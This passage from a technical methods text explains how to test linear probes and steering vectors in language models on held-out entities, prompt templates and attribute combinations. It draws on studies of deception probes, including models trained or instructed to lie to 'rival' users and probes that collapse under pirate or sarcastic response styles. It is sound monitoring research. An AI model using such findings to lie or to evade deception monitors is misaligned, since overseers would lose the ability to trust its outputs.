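Several later studies extend the work but do not repeat its hardest test. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) applies the world probe to models of many sizes but keeps the random 20% test set, so any gain in larger models could come from better encoding of which country a place is in. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares coordinate probes on fine-tuned models within Los Angeles. Some versions of these models were trained on the descriptions paired with their exact coordinates, and no split of the probe's data can remove that leak.

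Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tested commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They built a time axis by subtracting the vectors of a few texts at one end of a period from those of a few at the other, and built geographic axes in a similar way. They report that projections onto these axes recover meaningful chronological and spatial structure. With so few examples, the method can't learn a separate weight for each year or country. But they scored it by correlation, which stays the same if every estimate is shifted by the same amount, so they didn't test whether it recovers absolute position.

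Barenholtz repeated the block test with larger blocks, but on two models from 2023, Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. With each of five continents held out in turn, the probe on Llama-2-7B had an *R*² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both under a random split. Negative values mean the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The median longitude error for the Americas was 152.5°, which is close to the opposite side of the globe.

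The continent result is weaker evidence against the model having a map than it seems. Hardly any other places share the longitudes of the Americas, so the probe had to extrapolate beyond its training labels, and a linear probe might do that badly even if the model has a map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that models represent geography as a curved sheet. A linear probe would have to flatten the sheet, and a fit to one part might not apply to the rest.

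The probe for death dates was much less accurate when extrapolating than when filling a gap between periods it was trained on. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods of equal size and held out each in turn. For Llama-2-7B, the median error was 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. For the three periods in between, it was 133, 108 and 97 years, close to the 101 years under a random split. But the probe hardly ordered people within a century (a correlation of 0.12). Together with Gurnee and Tegmark's result for unseen centuries, this suggests that the model does represent historical time, but only coarsely.

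Barenholtz also tested, without holding anything out, whether the probe was only reading a place's country. The analysis removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from country and fitted a new probe to the remainder. The new probe's *R*² was at most 0.01, but after each country's average was subtracted, its predictions correlated with the true latitudes and longitudes at 0.55 and 0.53. Country membership alone would give correlations of 0, so the activations of Llama-2-7B contain information about position within countries. The drop in *R*² is less informative, because this procedure would also remove the distances between countries from a genuine map.

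In all these tests the held-out places are new to the probe but not to the model, whose training data included them. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) studied places that were new to the model too. Park trained small models on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by codes such as c_1234, and then fine-tuned them on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. A model fine-tuned on distances could use the new cities only in distance questions, while fine-tuning on angles improved a model's answers on every task. When a probe misplaces an obscure or recent entity, the direction may be fine, and the model may never have added that entity to its internal map.

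### Choosing the block

The right block is the smallest one that leaves the rival with nothing to go on. The following procedure finds it:

1. Write the rival as a rule that assigns a label to a new entity, and note which training examples the rule needs. For example, the country rival needs other places in the same country.
2. Put all entities that share the rival's feature into one block. A memorised label requires a block for each entity and its aliases, country membership a block for each country, and a feature for the Alps a block that crosses borders. If the feature is a word in the name, the block is every entity with that word.
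3. Check that the remaining training data include labels on both sides of the block's own. If they don't, as with the Americas or the earliest historical period, a failure may only show that the probe can't extrapolate.
4. Fit the same kind of probe to the rival's feature alone, such as a list of country labels, and score it on the same held-out blocks. Its score is the one to beat, and it may be better than chance.
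5. Refit the original probe after removing an equally large random set of entities. Holding out a New York borough removes a good part of the data, and this comparison shows how much of the drop comes from that.
6. Report the score for each block, with one measure that ignores an offset and one that doesn't.
7. Stop enlarging the blocks when the claim no longer covers the test. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) gives an example from software, where a model predicts how soon programmers will delete a line. Its concordance, a ranking score like AUROC, was 0.83 with a split by file, about 0.75 with a split by the commit (the batch of changes) that added the line, and 0.72 on later data. A split by repository gave the lowest score of all, but it measures transfer to unseen projects, which is a different question. Likewise, a claim that a direction gives the latitude of cities in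 familiar countries needs unseen cities, and a failure on an unseen continent doesn't refute it.

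## Holding out prompt templates

A direction can work on unseen cities and still depend on the sentence around them. If every training statement ended with a country's name, for example, the probe may have learned a pattern that holds only for activations at country names. Only testing on new templates can reveal this dependence.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Paris is a city in France" becomes "Paris lies in France" |
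| Statement or question | "Is Paris in France?" |
| Response style | the model answers in the voice of a pirate |
| System prompt | "Answer honestly" becomes "You are a careful geography teacher" |
| Chat markup | the same text with or without the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's |
| Language | "Paris est une ville de France" |
| Token position | the researcher reads the activation at the full stop instead of the last word |

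Some of these changes are larger than they look. Putting a statement inside a question changed the truth direction that Poulis and colleagues found. A new response style changes almost every word of the answer, because the model writes the answer itself.

A new template can accidentally change the kind of token a probe reads. "Paris is a city in France" ends with the country, while "France is home to Paris" ends with the city, so a probe that reads the last word gets a country from one and a city from the other. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes a worse case, in which reading a fixed position often picked up padding (filler that brings texts to the same length) or the end-of-text marker. The researchers instead located the closing bracket of the multiple-choice answer separately for each model. If a direction fails on a new template, it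 is worth printing the token that the probe read before blaming the direction.

### Template families

Testing a probe on ten paraphrases of one format is not much better than testing it on a single template. Suppose, using invented values, that a probe's AUROC on a template deviates from its long-run average because of the template's family (standard deviation 0.10) and its exact wording (standard deviation 0.02). The average over ten templates from one family then has a variance of 0.10² + 0.02²/10, or a standard deviation of 0.100. The standard deviation is 0.102 for a single template and 0.032 for the average over ten templates from ten different families, because the family deviations also average out.

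Directions can differ much more between families of prompt templates than within one. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions computed from prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as "hot → cold" for antonyms. Adding the vector to a model's activations pushes the model to perform the task. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same question format had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), but vectors for the same task from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were almost perpendicular.

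Grammar alone doesn't always show which family a prompt template belongs to. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built directions that switch which software tool a model calls. Rebuilding the directions from paraphrases, such as "Is it raining in Tokyo?" for "What is the weather in Tokyo?", hardly changed how well they worked, but indirect requests such as "Should I bring a jacket to Oslo?" made them weaker. The Tokyo paraphrase and the Oslo request are both yes-or-no questions, so sorting by sentence type would have put them in the same family.

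To sort templates, a researcher can record each one's value for every row of the table above and for anything else that might matter, such as how direct its question is. Templates that differ only in paraphrase form one family, and the whole family goes on one side of the split. The researcher should sort the templates before scoring any of them, or they may be tempted to call a template "different" because the probe failed on it.

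Picking test templates at random brings back the problem of a random split, because most of them would have close relatives in training.

### Splitting entities and templates together

Holding out entities and templates at the same time shows whether the two problems interact. Take 200 cities and 20 templates, which give 4,000 cells, each with a true and a false statement about one city in one template. Hold out 50 cities and one family of five templates:

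| Block | Cells | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Seen cities, seen templates | 150 × 15 = 2,250 | (training) |
| New cities, seen templates | 50 × 15 = 750 | the probe relied on the training cities or on groups they belong to |
| Seen cities, new templates | 150 × 5 = 750 | the probe relied on the wording, format or token position |
| New cities, new templates | 50 × 5 = 250 | either of these, or a combination of the two |

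Measuring a drop in score requires a baseline, and the score on the training cells is too high to serve as one. A better baseline is the score on 250 of the 2,250 cells, chosen at random and left out of training. The probe has not seen these examples, but their cities and templates both appear in its training data.

Suppose the reference AUROC is 0.97, and the probe gets 0.95 on new cities and 0.90 on new templates. If the two drops are separate, they should add up, and the last block (new cities in new templates) should score about 0.88. A score of 0.65 would mean that the 0.90 on new templates depended on familiar cities. This could happen if the probe had memorised the training claims and recognised them in new wordings. A claim about new cities in new templates therefore depends on the last block, even though it is the smallest.

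If performance drops only on the new templates, the concept may be hard to read from those prompts along any direction, or it may lie along a different direction, which a probe refitted on those templates would find.

AUROC also depends on whether the researcher pools the templates. Suppose a true statement scores 2 and a false one scores 1 in one template, while in another they score 5 and 4. The true statement ranks higher within each template, so each template has an AUROC of 1. If the researcher pools the templates, the true statement that scores 2 ranks below the false one that scores 4, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Researchers should report both the average within templates, which tests the direction, and the pooled figure, which tests whether one cut-off can serve all the templates.

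### Deception probes and the prompt used to fit them

Deception research has measured most directly how much the fitting template matters. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, each to distinguish between a system prompt asking for honesty and one asking for deception, placed before the same factual statements. The default pair tells the model to pretend to be "an honest person" or "a deceptive person" making statements about the world. They varied the prompt pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens, and scored every probe on examples from three deception datasets.

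On Gemma, the prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair accounted for 71.0%. Testing such a probe only on new facts, layers and tokens would have covered less than a tenth of the variance on Gemma.

The 70.6% reflects differences in content as well as wording, because some of the prompt pairs describe different kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, while 34 others rephrase the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. The collection also includes seven control pairs about harmless behaviour, such as joking. If any of the 2,000 probes used these, some of the variance comes from probes that would not be expected to detect deception. Repeating the analysis with only the 34 rephrasings would show how much the wording matters.

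Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, because changing the facts made little difference. A probe that recognises a particular instruction could also produce this result. The default probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on a dataset that explicitly prompts the model to lie, much like the prompts used to fit the probe. On known facts from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, its AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than chance. Choosing the prompt pair that worked best on the MASK data raised this to 0.697, though this selection used the test data.

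The researchers also fitted the probe on statements they had inserted into the conversation as though the model had written them, but tested it on responses the model wrote itself. The lower scores could therefore come from the new prompts, the new kinds of deception or the switch to the model's own text. Comparing the probe's scores on inserted statements and on the model's own answers, using the same new prompts for both, would isolate the effect of that switch.

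### Eight styles of lying

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026; not the Kumar of the max-margin lemma) changed the response style but kept the instruction to lie. Four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, each answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt asking for honest answers and once with one asking for false answers. A logistic-regression probe learned to distinguish the two conditions from the activation at the last token of the answer.

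Kumar then asked for answers in eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. Kumar tested the frozen probe on 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each style. In a second experiment on two of the models, Kumar added the pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the training data and tested on the other four styles. The table gives the mean AUROC for each test.

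| Training and test | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: neutral training, neutral test | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| First experiment: neutral training, all eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| First experiment: neutral training, the four later held out | 0.653 | 0.778 | 0.592 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment: neutral training, four held-out styles | – | 0.916 | – | 0.921 |
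| Second experiment: neutral and four other styles, four held-out styles | – | 0.979 | – | 0.983 |

The first experiment shows that a probe's near-perfect score on neutral answers can guarantee little about its performance on answers written in a requested style. Kumar suggests that larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully and so overwrite the cues the probe learned. The smallest model doesn't fit a simple trend, perhaps because it follows style instructions poorly.

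Most of the 27B probe's recovery on the held-out styles came before the training data changed. The table therefore doesn't support Kumar's conclusion from the second experiment that the collapse at 27B came entirely from narrow training data. Between the experiments, the probe moved from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained only on neutral answers already scored 0.921 on the held-out styles, up from 0.485. Adding four styles to the training data raised this by 0.062. The 4B probe also improved, from 0.778 to 0.916, without any added styles, and Kumar explains the change only for the 27B model.

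Adding styles still helps, but unevenly. At 27B, the childlike and slang styles were already at 0.989 or higher. The Shakespearean style rose from 0.902 to 0.999 and the sarcastic style from 0.793 to 0.932.

Prompts in all eight styles also begin with either "Answer honestly" or "Deliberately give a false answer", followed by a sentence about style. By the sorting rule above, the held-out styles are new families for response style but not for the instruction, so the probe could simply detect the request for a false answer.

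In Kumar's data, between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers still contained the correct answer, because the model failed to lie or refused to. The probe ranked these above the honest answers as reliably as it did the successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both groups in both the 4B and 27B models. Kumar acknowledges that this suggests the probe detects the prompt rather than deceptive output. The probe could still be useful for detecting when a model has been instructed to deceive.

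### Steering vectors on new prompts

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. It can fail on a new template even if a probe along the same direction still works, so it needs a separate test on held-out templates.

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) introduced a common version of this test. The researchers fitted vectors on a basic prompt, then tested them on prompts with added text that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. They measured steerability, which is how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rises as more of the vector is added, with preference measured as a difference in log-probability. Negative steerability means that the vector lowers this preference. Behaviours that were easy to steer on the basic prompt tended to be easy to steer on the changed prompts,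 with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B.

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a similar test on the same two models with 13 behaviours. For ordinary difference-of-means vectors at a fixed layer, mean steerability on Llama was 1.26 on the basic prompt and between 1.03 and 1.50 on four changed prompts. On Qwen it fell from 1.49 to between 0.94 and 1.43. Some individual vectors had the opposite effect despite these positive averages. On Qwen, the narcissism vector had negative steerability when the system prompt encouraged narcissism, and so did the openness vector when the user's message discouraged openness.

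Results on function vectors seem to conflict. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested them on 12 tasks and six models, with eight templates per task in four styles: natural, symbolic, question and formal. Nadaf fitted a vector on each template and tested it on the other seven, giving 56 ordered pairs per task. For tasks where the vectors worked at all, accuracy barely fell on new templates. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by less than 0.10 for plurals, antonyms and past tenses, and the largest drop was 0.176, for translation into Spanish.

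Opiełka and colleagues found much larger failures, in which vectors for a task also carried the format of the prompts they came from. Their test prompts mixed examples of two tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French, and ended with a new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation. Adding the antonym vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from French prompts mostly promoted pieces of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

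The two studies' results probably differ because of their templates. Nadaf's four styles all ask for a short open-ended answer, so they count as one family by Opiełka and colleagues' standard. Every one of Nadaf's templates also names the task, as in "What is the antonym of {X}?", so the vector only has to strengthen an instruction already in the prompt. In the mixed prompts, the vector has to determine the task. Nadaf also reports the best accuracy over all layers and strengths, so the transfer scores are optimistic if the layer and strength were chosen using the test examples.

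Similarity between vectors can't replace these tests. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, yet all seven types worked on average and none was clearly the best. In Nadaf's data, cosine similarity explained at most an additional 1.1% of the variance in transfer once the task was known.

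A vector can also fail on a new template because no vector works on that template. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a vector's effect depends mainly on the setting where researchers apply it, and much less on the setting where they fitted it. The control is to fit a second vector on the new template. If the second vector also fails, the first vector's failure is not evidence of poor transfer.

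### Does adding templates only move the boundary?

Training on more templates may never produce a general direction. Kumar's second probe works on Shakespearean answers after training on pirate ones, but both are short factual answers to a single question with a prompt that names a style. No one has tested whether this generalises to a conversation in French or a report written after an hour of using tools. If developers add each template that breaks the probe to the training set, they can no longer use those templates as tests, and the next failure will come from a template they haven't thought of.

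The objection is right about scope, since Kumar tested the second probe only on styled answers to the same kind of question. The original 27B probe had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-play conversations and 0.147 on the MASK-based dataset, and the second probe's good scores on sarcastic answers are no reason to expect it to do better on either.

At 27B, adding styles to the training data raised the probe's mean score by 0.062 on unseen styles and 0.085 on the ones in training, so most of the benefit carried over. Added templates can improve scores on unseen styles because they break the link between the label and accidental differences between the honest and deceptive answers in the neutral data, such as length or tone. But all of Kumar's templates preserve the link between the label and the instruction to lie, so adding more of them can't break it.

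A vector may still depend partly on format even when its training set is deliberately varied. The 2024 steering study balanced its data so that the target answer was A as often as B, but for many behaviours the vectors still worked better on one letter than the other. Opiełka and colleagues had more success by selecting the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose outputs grouped prompts by task across all three formats. A vector built from these heads raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points when it came from English, French and multiple-choice prompts. Its effects were generally weaker than those of the function vector in the matching format. The selection had also used all three formats, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a fourth.

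Researchers can test whether training on more prompt templates improves a probe's performance on templates it has not seen. They set one template family aside and train on one other family, then two, then three, keeping the total number of training examples fixed and scoring the held-out family each time. If the held-out score rises towards the score on familiar templates, the direction is becoming less dependent on format. If it stays flat while each added family improves only its own score, the added templates are not helping that probe generalise. The order in which families are added can affect the scores, so it helps to repeat the procedure with a different family held out. One further family should stay unused until the training set is final, because a family that has guided any decision about the probe is no longer a fair test of it.

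## Holding out combinations of attributes

An affirmative statement about a city's location is true exactly when the two names in it go together, so testing on new cities or new affirmative templates can't show whether a direction tracks truth or that association. Separating the two requires a counterfactual combination, such as a negated statement, which is false when the names go together.

### An activation with two numbers

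A small example without noise shows how aliased labels distort a fit. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers (*t*, 2*c*), where *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *c* is a confounder. For the city statements, let *c* be 1 if the names belong together and −1 if they don't. Then *t* = *c* in affirmative statements and *t* = −*c* in negated ones.

| Statement | *t* | *c* | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
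|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

Training on the two affirmative statements gives a max-margin direction proportional to (1, 2), because the boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between their activations. The difference of means gives the same direction. The true negated statement scores −3 and the false one scores 3, so the AUROC on the negated statements is 0. The direction (1, 0) would classify all four statements correctly, but its margin on the training statements is only 1, compared with √5 (about 2.2) for (1, 2).

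Adding "Paris is not in Spain" to the training set changes the max-margin direction to (1, 0). The true statements are now at (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the false one is at (−1, −2), directly across from (1, −2). The new direction correctly gives "Paris is not in France" a score of −1, although no training statement combined *t* = −1 with *c* = 1.

The difference of means still ranks the two negated statements in reverse, because truth and the confounder remain correlated in this training set. With equal numbers of the three kinds of statement, the true mean is (1, 0) and the false mean is (−1, −2), so the difference is (2, 2). Taking the difference only among statements with *c* = −1, where both truth values occur, avoids the problem and gives (2, 0).

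A direction can also pass the test on negated statements while relying on the confounder. If the activation is (*at*, *bc*), with *a* and *b* positive, training on *t* = *c* gives the direction (*a*, *b*). On the cases with *t* = −*c*, true statements score *a*² − *b*² and false ones *b*² − *a*². The AUROC is 1 whenever *a* is even slightly larger than *b*, so a new template that increased the second component could reverse the ranking of true and false statements.

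### When the attributes interact

Three combinations were enough in this example because the four activations form a rectangle. The activation for "Paris is not in France" equals the sum of the two affirmative activations minus the one for "Paris is not in Spain". Scores along any direction satisfy the same equation, so three of them determine the fourth.

This fails if the activation also depends on the interaction of *t* and *c*, their product *tc*. In the city statements, *tc* is the polarity, 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. Suppose the activation is (*t*, 2*c*, 2*tc*). Fitting the same three statements now gives a max-margin direction proportional to (1, 1, −1). Both true statements score 1 and the false one scores −5, but the unseen false statement "Paris is not in France" scores 3, higher than either true statement. The direction (1, 0, 0) would still classify all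 four correctly, but the three fitted statements don't provide enough information to find it.

With a weaker interaction, as in (*t*, 2*c*, *tc*), the unseen false statement correctly ranks below both true ones but still falls on the wrong side of the cut-off. AUROC would not detect this error.

In the worst case, the activation contains only (2*c*, 2*tc*), with no separate number for truth. Truth then depends on whether the two attributes match, an exclusive-or (XOR). The two true activations have the same sum as the two false ones, so if a linear probe puts both true statements above its cut-off and one false statement below, the other false statement must also be above it. No linear probe can therefore classify all four combinations correctly. Fitting a probe on all four distinguishes this case from one where a truth direction exists but three combinations failed to reveal it.

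*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves that, under three conditions on how well a readout must generalise, an image model's representation must be a sum of one part per concept, with different concepts' parts perpendicular. Real models had this structure only partly, and those closer to it did better on unseen combinations.

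### Leave-one-combination-out and its older relative

In leave-one-combination-out testing, the researcher fits a direction on every combination of attribute values except one, then tests the frozen direction on the combination left out. They repeat this for each combination. Each individual value, such as "negated" or "false", still occurs in training, so only the pairing is new in the test.

When the label is one of the attributes, the held-out combination contains only true or only false statements, so AUROC cannot be computed on it alone. If false negated statements are held out, for example, the researcher can rank them against new true negated ones and report how many fall on the correct side of the cut-off chosen on the training data. It helps to report each combination separately. For image models, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) finds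 that almost no architecture generalises properly to unseen pairings of shape and size, while some other pairings are much easier. The number of training combinations also matters. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), nonlinear probes trained on image models' features became more accurate on unseen combinations as the training combinations became more diverse.

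Neuroscientists have used a stricter test of the same kind, cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, define it as a linear decoder's performance on experimental conditions left out of its training, averaged over all ways of choosing those conditions. With two attributes of two values each, the decoder is trained on two of the four combinations and tested on the other two. An ordinary decoding test also uses new trials, but they come from the same conditions as the training trials.

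Training on only two combinations of polarity and association always confounds truth with another attribute. If all the training statements are affirmative, truth is confounded with association, which is whether the names belong together. If the names always belong together, truth is confounded with polarity, because "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false. With three combinations, truth differs from each of these attributes on at least one example. A direction may therefore fail when trained on two combinations but pass when trained on three.

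Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in monkeys that had to work out which of two unsignalled rules was in force. The rule, which they call the context, changed the correct response to each of four images. There are 35 ways to divide the resulting eight conditions into two groups of four. Ordinary linear decoders could read most of these divisions in every brain area studied, but few divisions had a CCGP above chance. Just after an image appeared, a decoder read the context from one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP for context was at chance, meaning that the direction used to read the context did not carry over to new conditions.

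The paper found a similar gap in a small artificial neural network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. Linear decoders could read all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two equal groups from the second hidden layer with accuracy close to 1, but only the two splits that the network had learned to report had a significant CCGP. With so few conditions and so many neurons, a decoder can fit almost any split, just as a probe could memorise labels for the 400 city claims.

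In all three brain areas, CCGP for context was also lower on trials where the monkey made a mistake, while ordinary decoding accuracy didn't differ significantly between correct and error trials. This correlation with behaviour doesn't establish that the animals used the transferable direction.

### Truth crossed with negation

In language models, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied the two attributes in the city example. They took true and false statements on six topics, including the cities, and negated each by inserting "not". They then modelled the activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct as

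*h* ≈ *μ* + *τt*<sub>G</sub> + *τpt*<sub>P</sub>

where *τ* is 1 for true and −1 for false, *p* is 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated, and *μ* is the average activation for that topic and polarity. The general truth direction *t*<sub>G</sub> points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction *t*<sub>P</sub> points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

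The product *τp* is 1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. For the cities, *t*<sub>P</sub> is therefore the direction for association ("these names go together"), which is *c* in the two-number example. Whether an encoding counts as an interaction depends on which attributes the researcher chooses. This one is an interaction if the attributes are truth and polarity, but additive if they are truth and association.

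The model also explains why a direction fitted only to affirmative statements fails. The difference between mean true and mean false activations is 2(*t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>) on affirmative statements, which is the fitted direction, and 2(*t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>) on negated ones. Their dot product is 4(‖*t*<sub>G</sub>‖² − ‖*t*<sub>P</sub>‖²), so the fitted direction ranks false negated statements above true ones when *t*<sub>P</sub> is longer than *t*<sub>G</sub>. The reversal that Poulis and colleagues found in layers 4 to 10, and the later recovery, would fit a *t*<sub>P</sub> that is longer than *t*<sub>G</sub> in early layers and shorter in later ones, though they used the newer Llama 3.1.

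Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from all but one topic and tested them on the remaining one. The AUROC of *t*<sub>G</sub> was close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. For *t*<sub>P</sub> it was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The fit included all four combinations of truth and polarity, so the result shows generalization to new topics but not that three combinations would have been enough. *t*<sub>G</sub> also worked on two new kinds of sentence, logical combinations of statements and German translations.

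Removing the plane spanned by *t*<sub>G</sub> and *t*<sub>P</sub> left other truth-related features in place. A probe could still separate true from false city statements, but its direction failed on other topics, so crossing truth with polarity doesn't replace tests on new subject matter.

Accuracy on new topics didn't predict accuracy on lies either. The researchers' classifier projects activations onto *t*<sub>G</sub> and a polarity direction, which lets the cut-off differ between affirmative and negated statements. On unseen topics, it was 93.9% accurate and logistic regression was 94.6% accurate. On 104 replies from role-play scenarios, 49 of them lies, the classifier was 93.8% accurate and logistic regression was 79% accurate. Logistic regression's accuracy on these replies had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across training runs. One author sorted the replies by hand.

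### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu built a game in which aliasing is exact. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, answering with one of two letters. The prompt gives a new code for the letters on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by recognising a particular letter.

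In the notation of the two-number example, *t* is the bit and *c* is the answer that the game prescribes. Ally trials have *t* = *c* and rival trials have *t* = −*c*. On ally trials, fitting a probe to the truth therefore gives the same probe as fitting it to the prescribed answer.

On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the bit. If the probe ranks a pair of trials correctly for one label, it therefore ranks that pair wrongly for the other, and a tie counts as half for both. The probe's AUROCs for the bit and the prescribed answer therefore add up to exactly one. Jayabahu checked this sum in 751 combinations of model setup and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error. The check only tests the software, since the labels guarantee the result.

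Jayabahu trained some models by reinforcement learning, rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, and told others in the system prompt to deceive rivals. For each model, Jayabahu fitted one probe to ally trials only and another to a mixture of ally and rival trials, both with the true bit as the label. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for truth on held-out rival trials at the final layer.

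| Model | How it learned to deceive | False answers to rivals | Ally-only probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | rewards, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rewards, but one fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
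| Mistral-7B | rewards, but one fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The mixed probe shows that the truth was still represented in Gemma's activations, so the AUROC of 0.006 should not be taken as evidence that training had taught Gemma to hide it. In four reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the mixed and ally-only probe directions at the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59, so the mixed probe is not the ally-only probe with its sign changed, which would give a similarity of −1.

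An important flaw in the comparison is that the mixed probe had 700 training trials and the ally-only probe had about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. Too little data probably didn't cause the 0.006, since it should push the score towards 0.5, and more ally trials would have the same aliased labels. But it could explain part of the mixed probe's advantage. The mixed probe had also trained on all four combinations of bit and listener, so its score of 1.000 shows that the bit is readable but doesn't show that a direction transfers to a new combination. Jayabahu didn't keep the mixed probe's scores on held-out ally trials.

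The ally-only probe didn't reverse in the two models that told every rival the same bit, which made about half of their answers to rivals false by chance. If *c* is the answer the model is about to give, it is constant on those rival trials, so only *t* can rank them. This would explain the high scores, but Jayabahu didn't report the test for it, which is to score the probe against both the prescribed and the actual answer where the two differ.

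The reversal also depended on depth. In every reversing model whose layers Jayabahu plotted, the ally-only probe ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layer. In one Gemma run, the probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.354 by layer 26 and was 0 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. In the two-number example, this would happen if *b* overtook *a* as the model prepared its answer.

In eight comparisons outside the Llama family, the ally-only probe scored 0 on both the model trained with rewards to deceive and the model instructed to deceive. Both models followed the game perfectly in these comparisons. An early result on Llama-3.1-8B had suggested that training a model to deceive affects its activations differently from instructing it to. There, the probe scored 0 on the reward-trained model and at least 0.985 on the instructed one, but the instructed model lied on only 73.5% of rival trials.

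### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare prompts often refit the probe on each one, but refitting can itself make the results differ. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, in a simpler game where the model answers with the bit itself. Probes fitted only on ally trials, separately for 14 of the versions, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. One probe, fitted on the remaining version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials.

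On one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual validation test did not distinguish between them.

The two-number example suggests how this could happen. Suppose the activation under the new instruction is (*t*, 1.2*c*). Refitting on ally trials gives the direction (1, 1.2), which scores a rival trial with *t* = 1 at 1 − 1.44 = −0.44. A frozen direction of (1, 0.5) scores the same trial at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Both directions classify all ally trials correctly, but they rank rival trials in opposite orders. When *a* and *b* are nearly equal, a small change in the activations can reverse the refitted probe's ranking of rival trials.

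Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread. Two instructions produced lies on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Across 12 pairs of instructions with similar rates of lying, the refitted scores differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen scores differed by a median of 0.025 across the 10 pairs where they were available for both instructions.

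Refitting a probe is sometimes more informative than freezing it. Jayabahu also froze mixed probes from the original game and tested them on a version in which the model has to work out the bit. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. The bit was still readable in the new version, but along a different direction.

### A bit the model must work out

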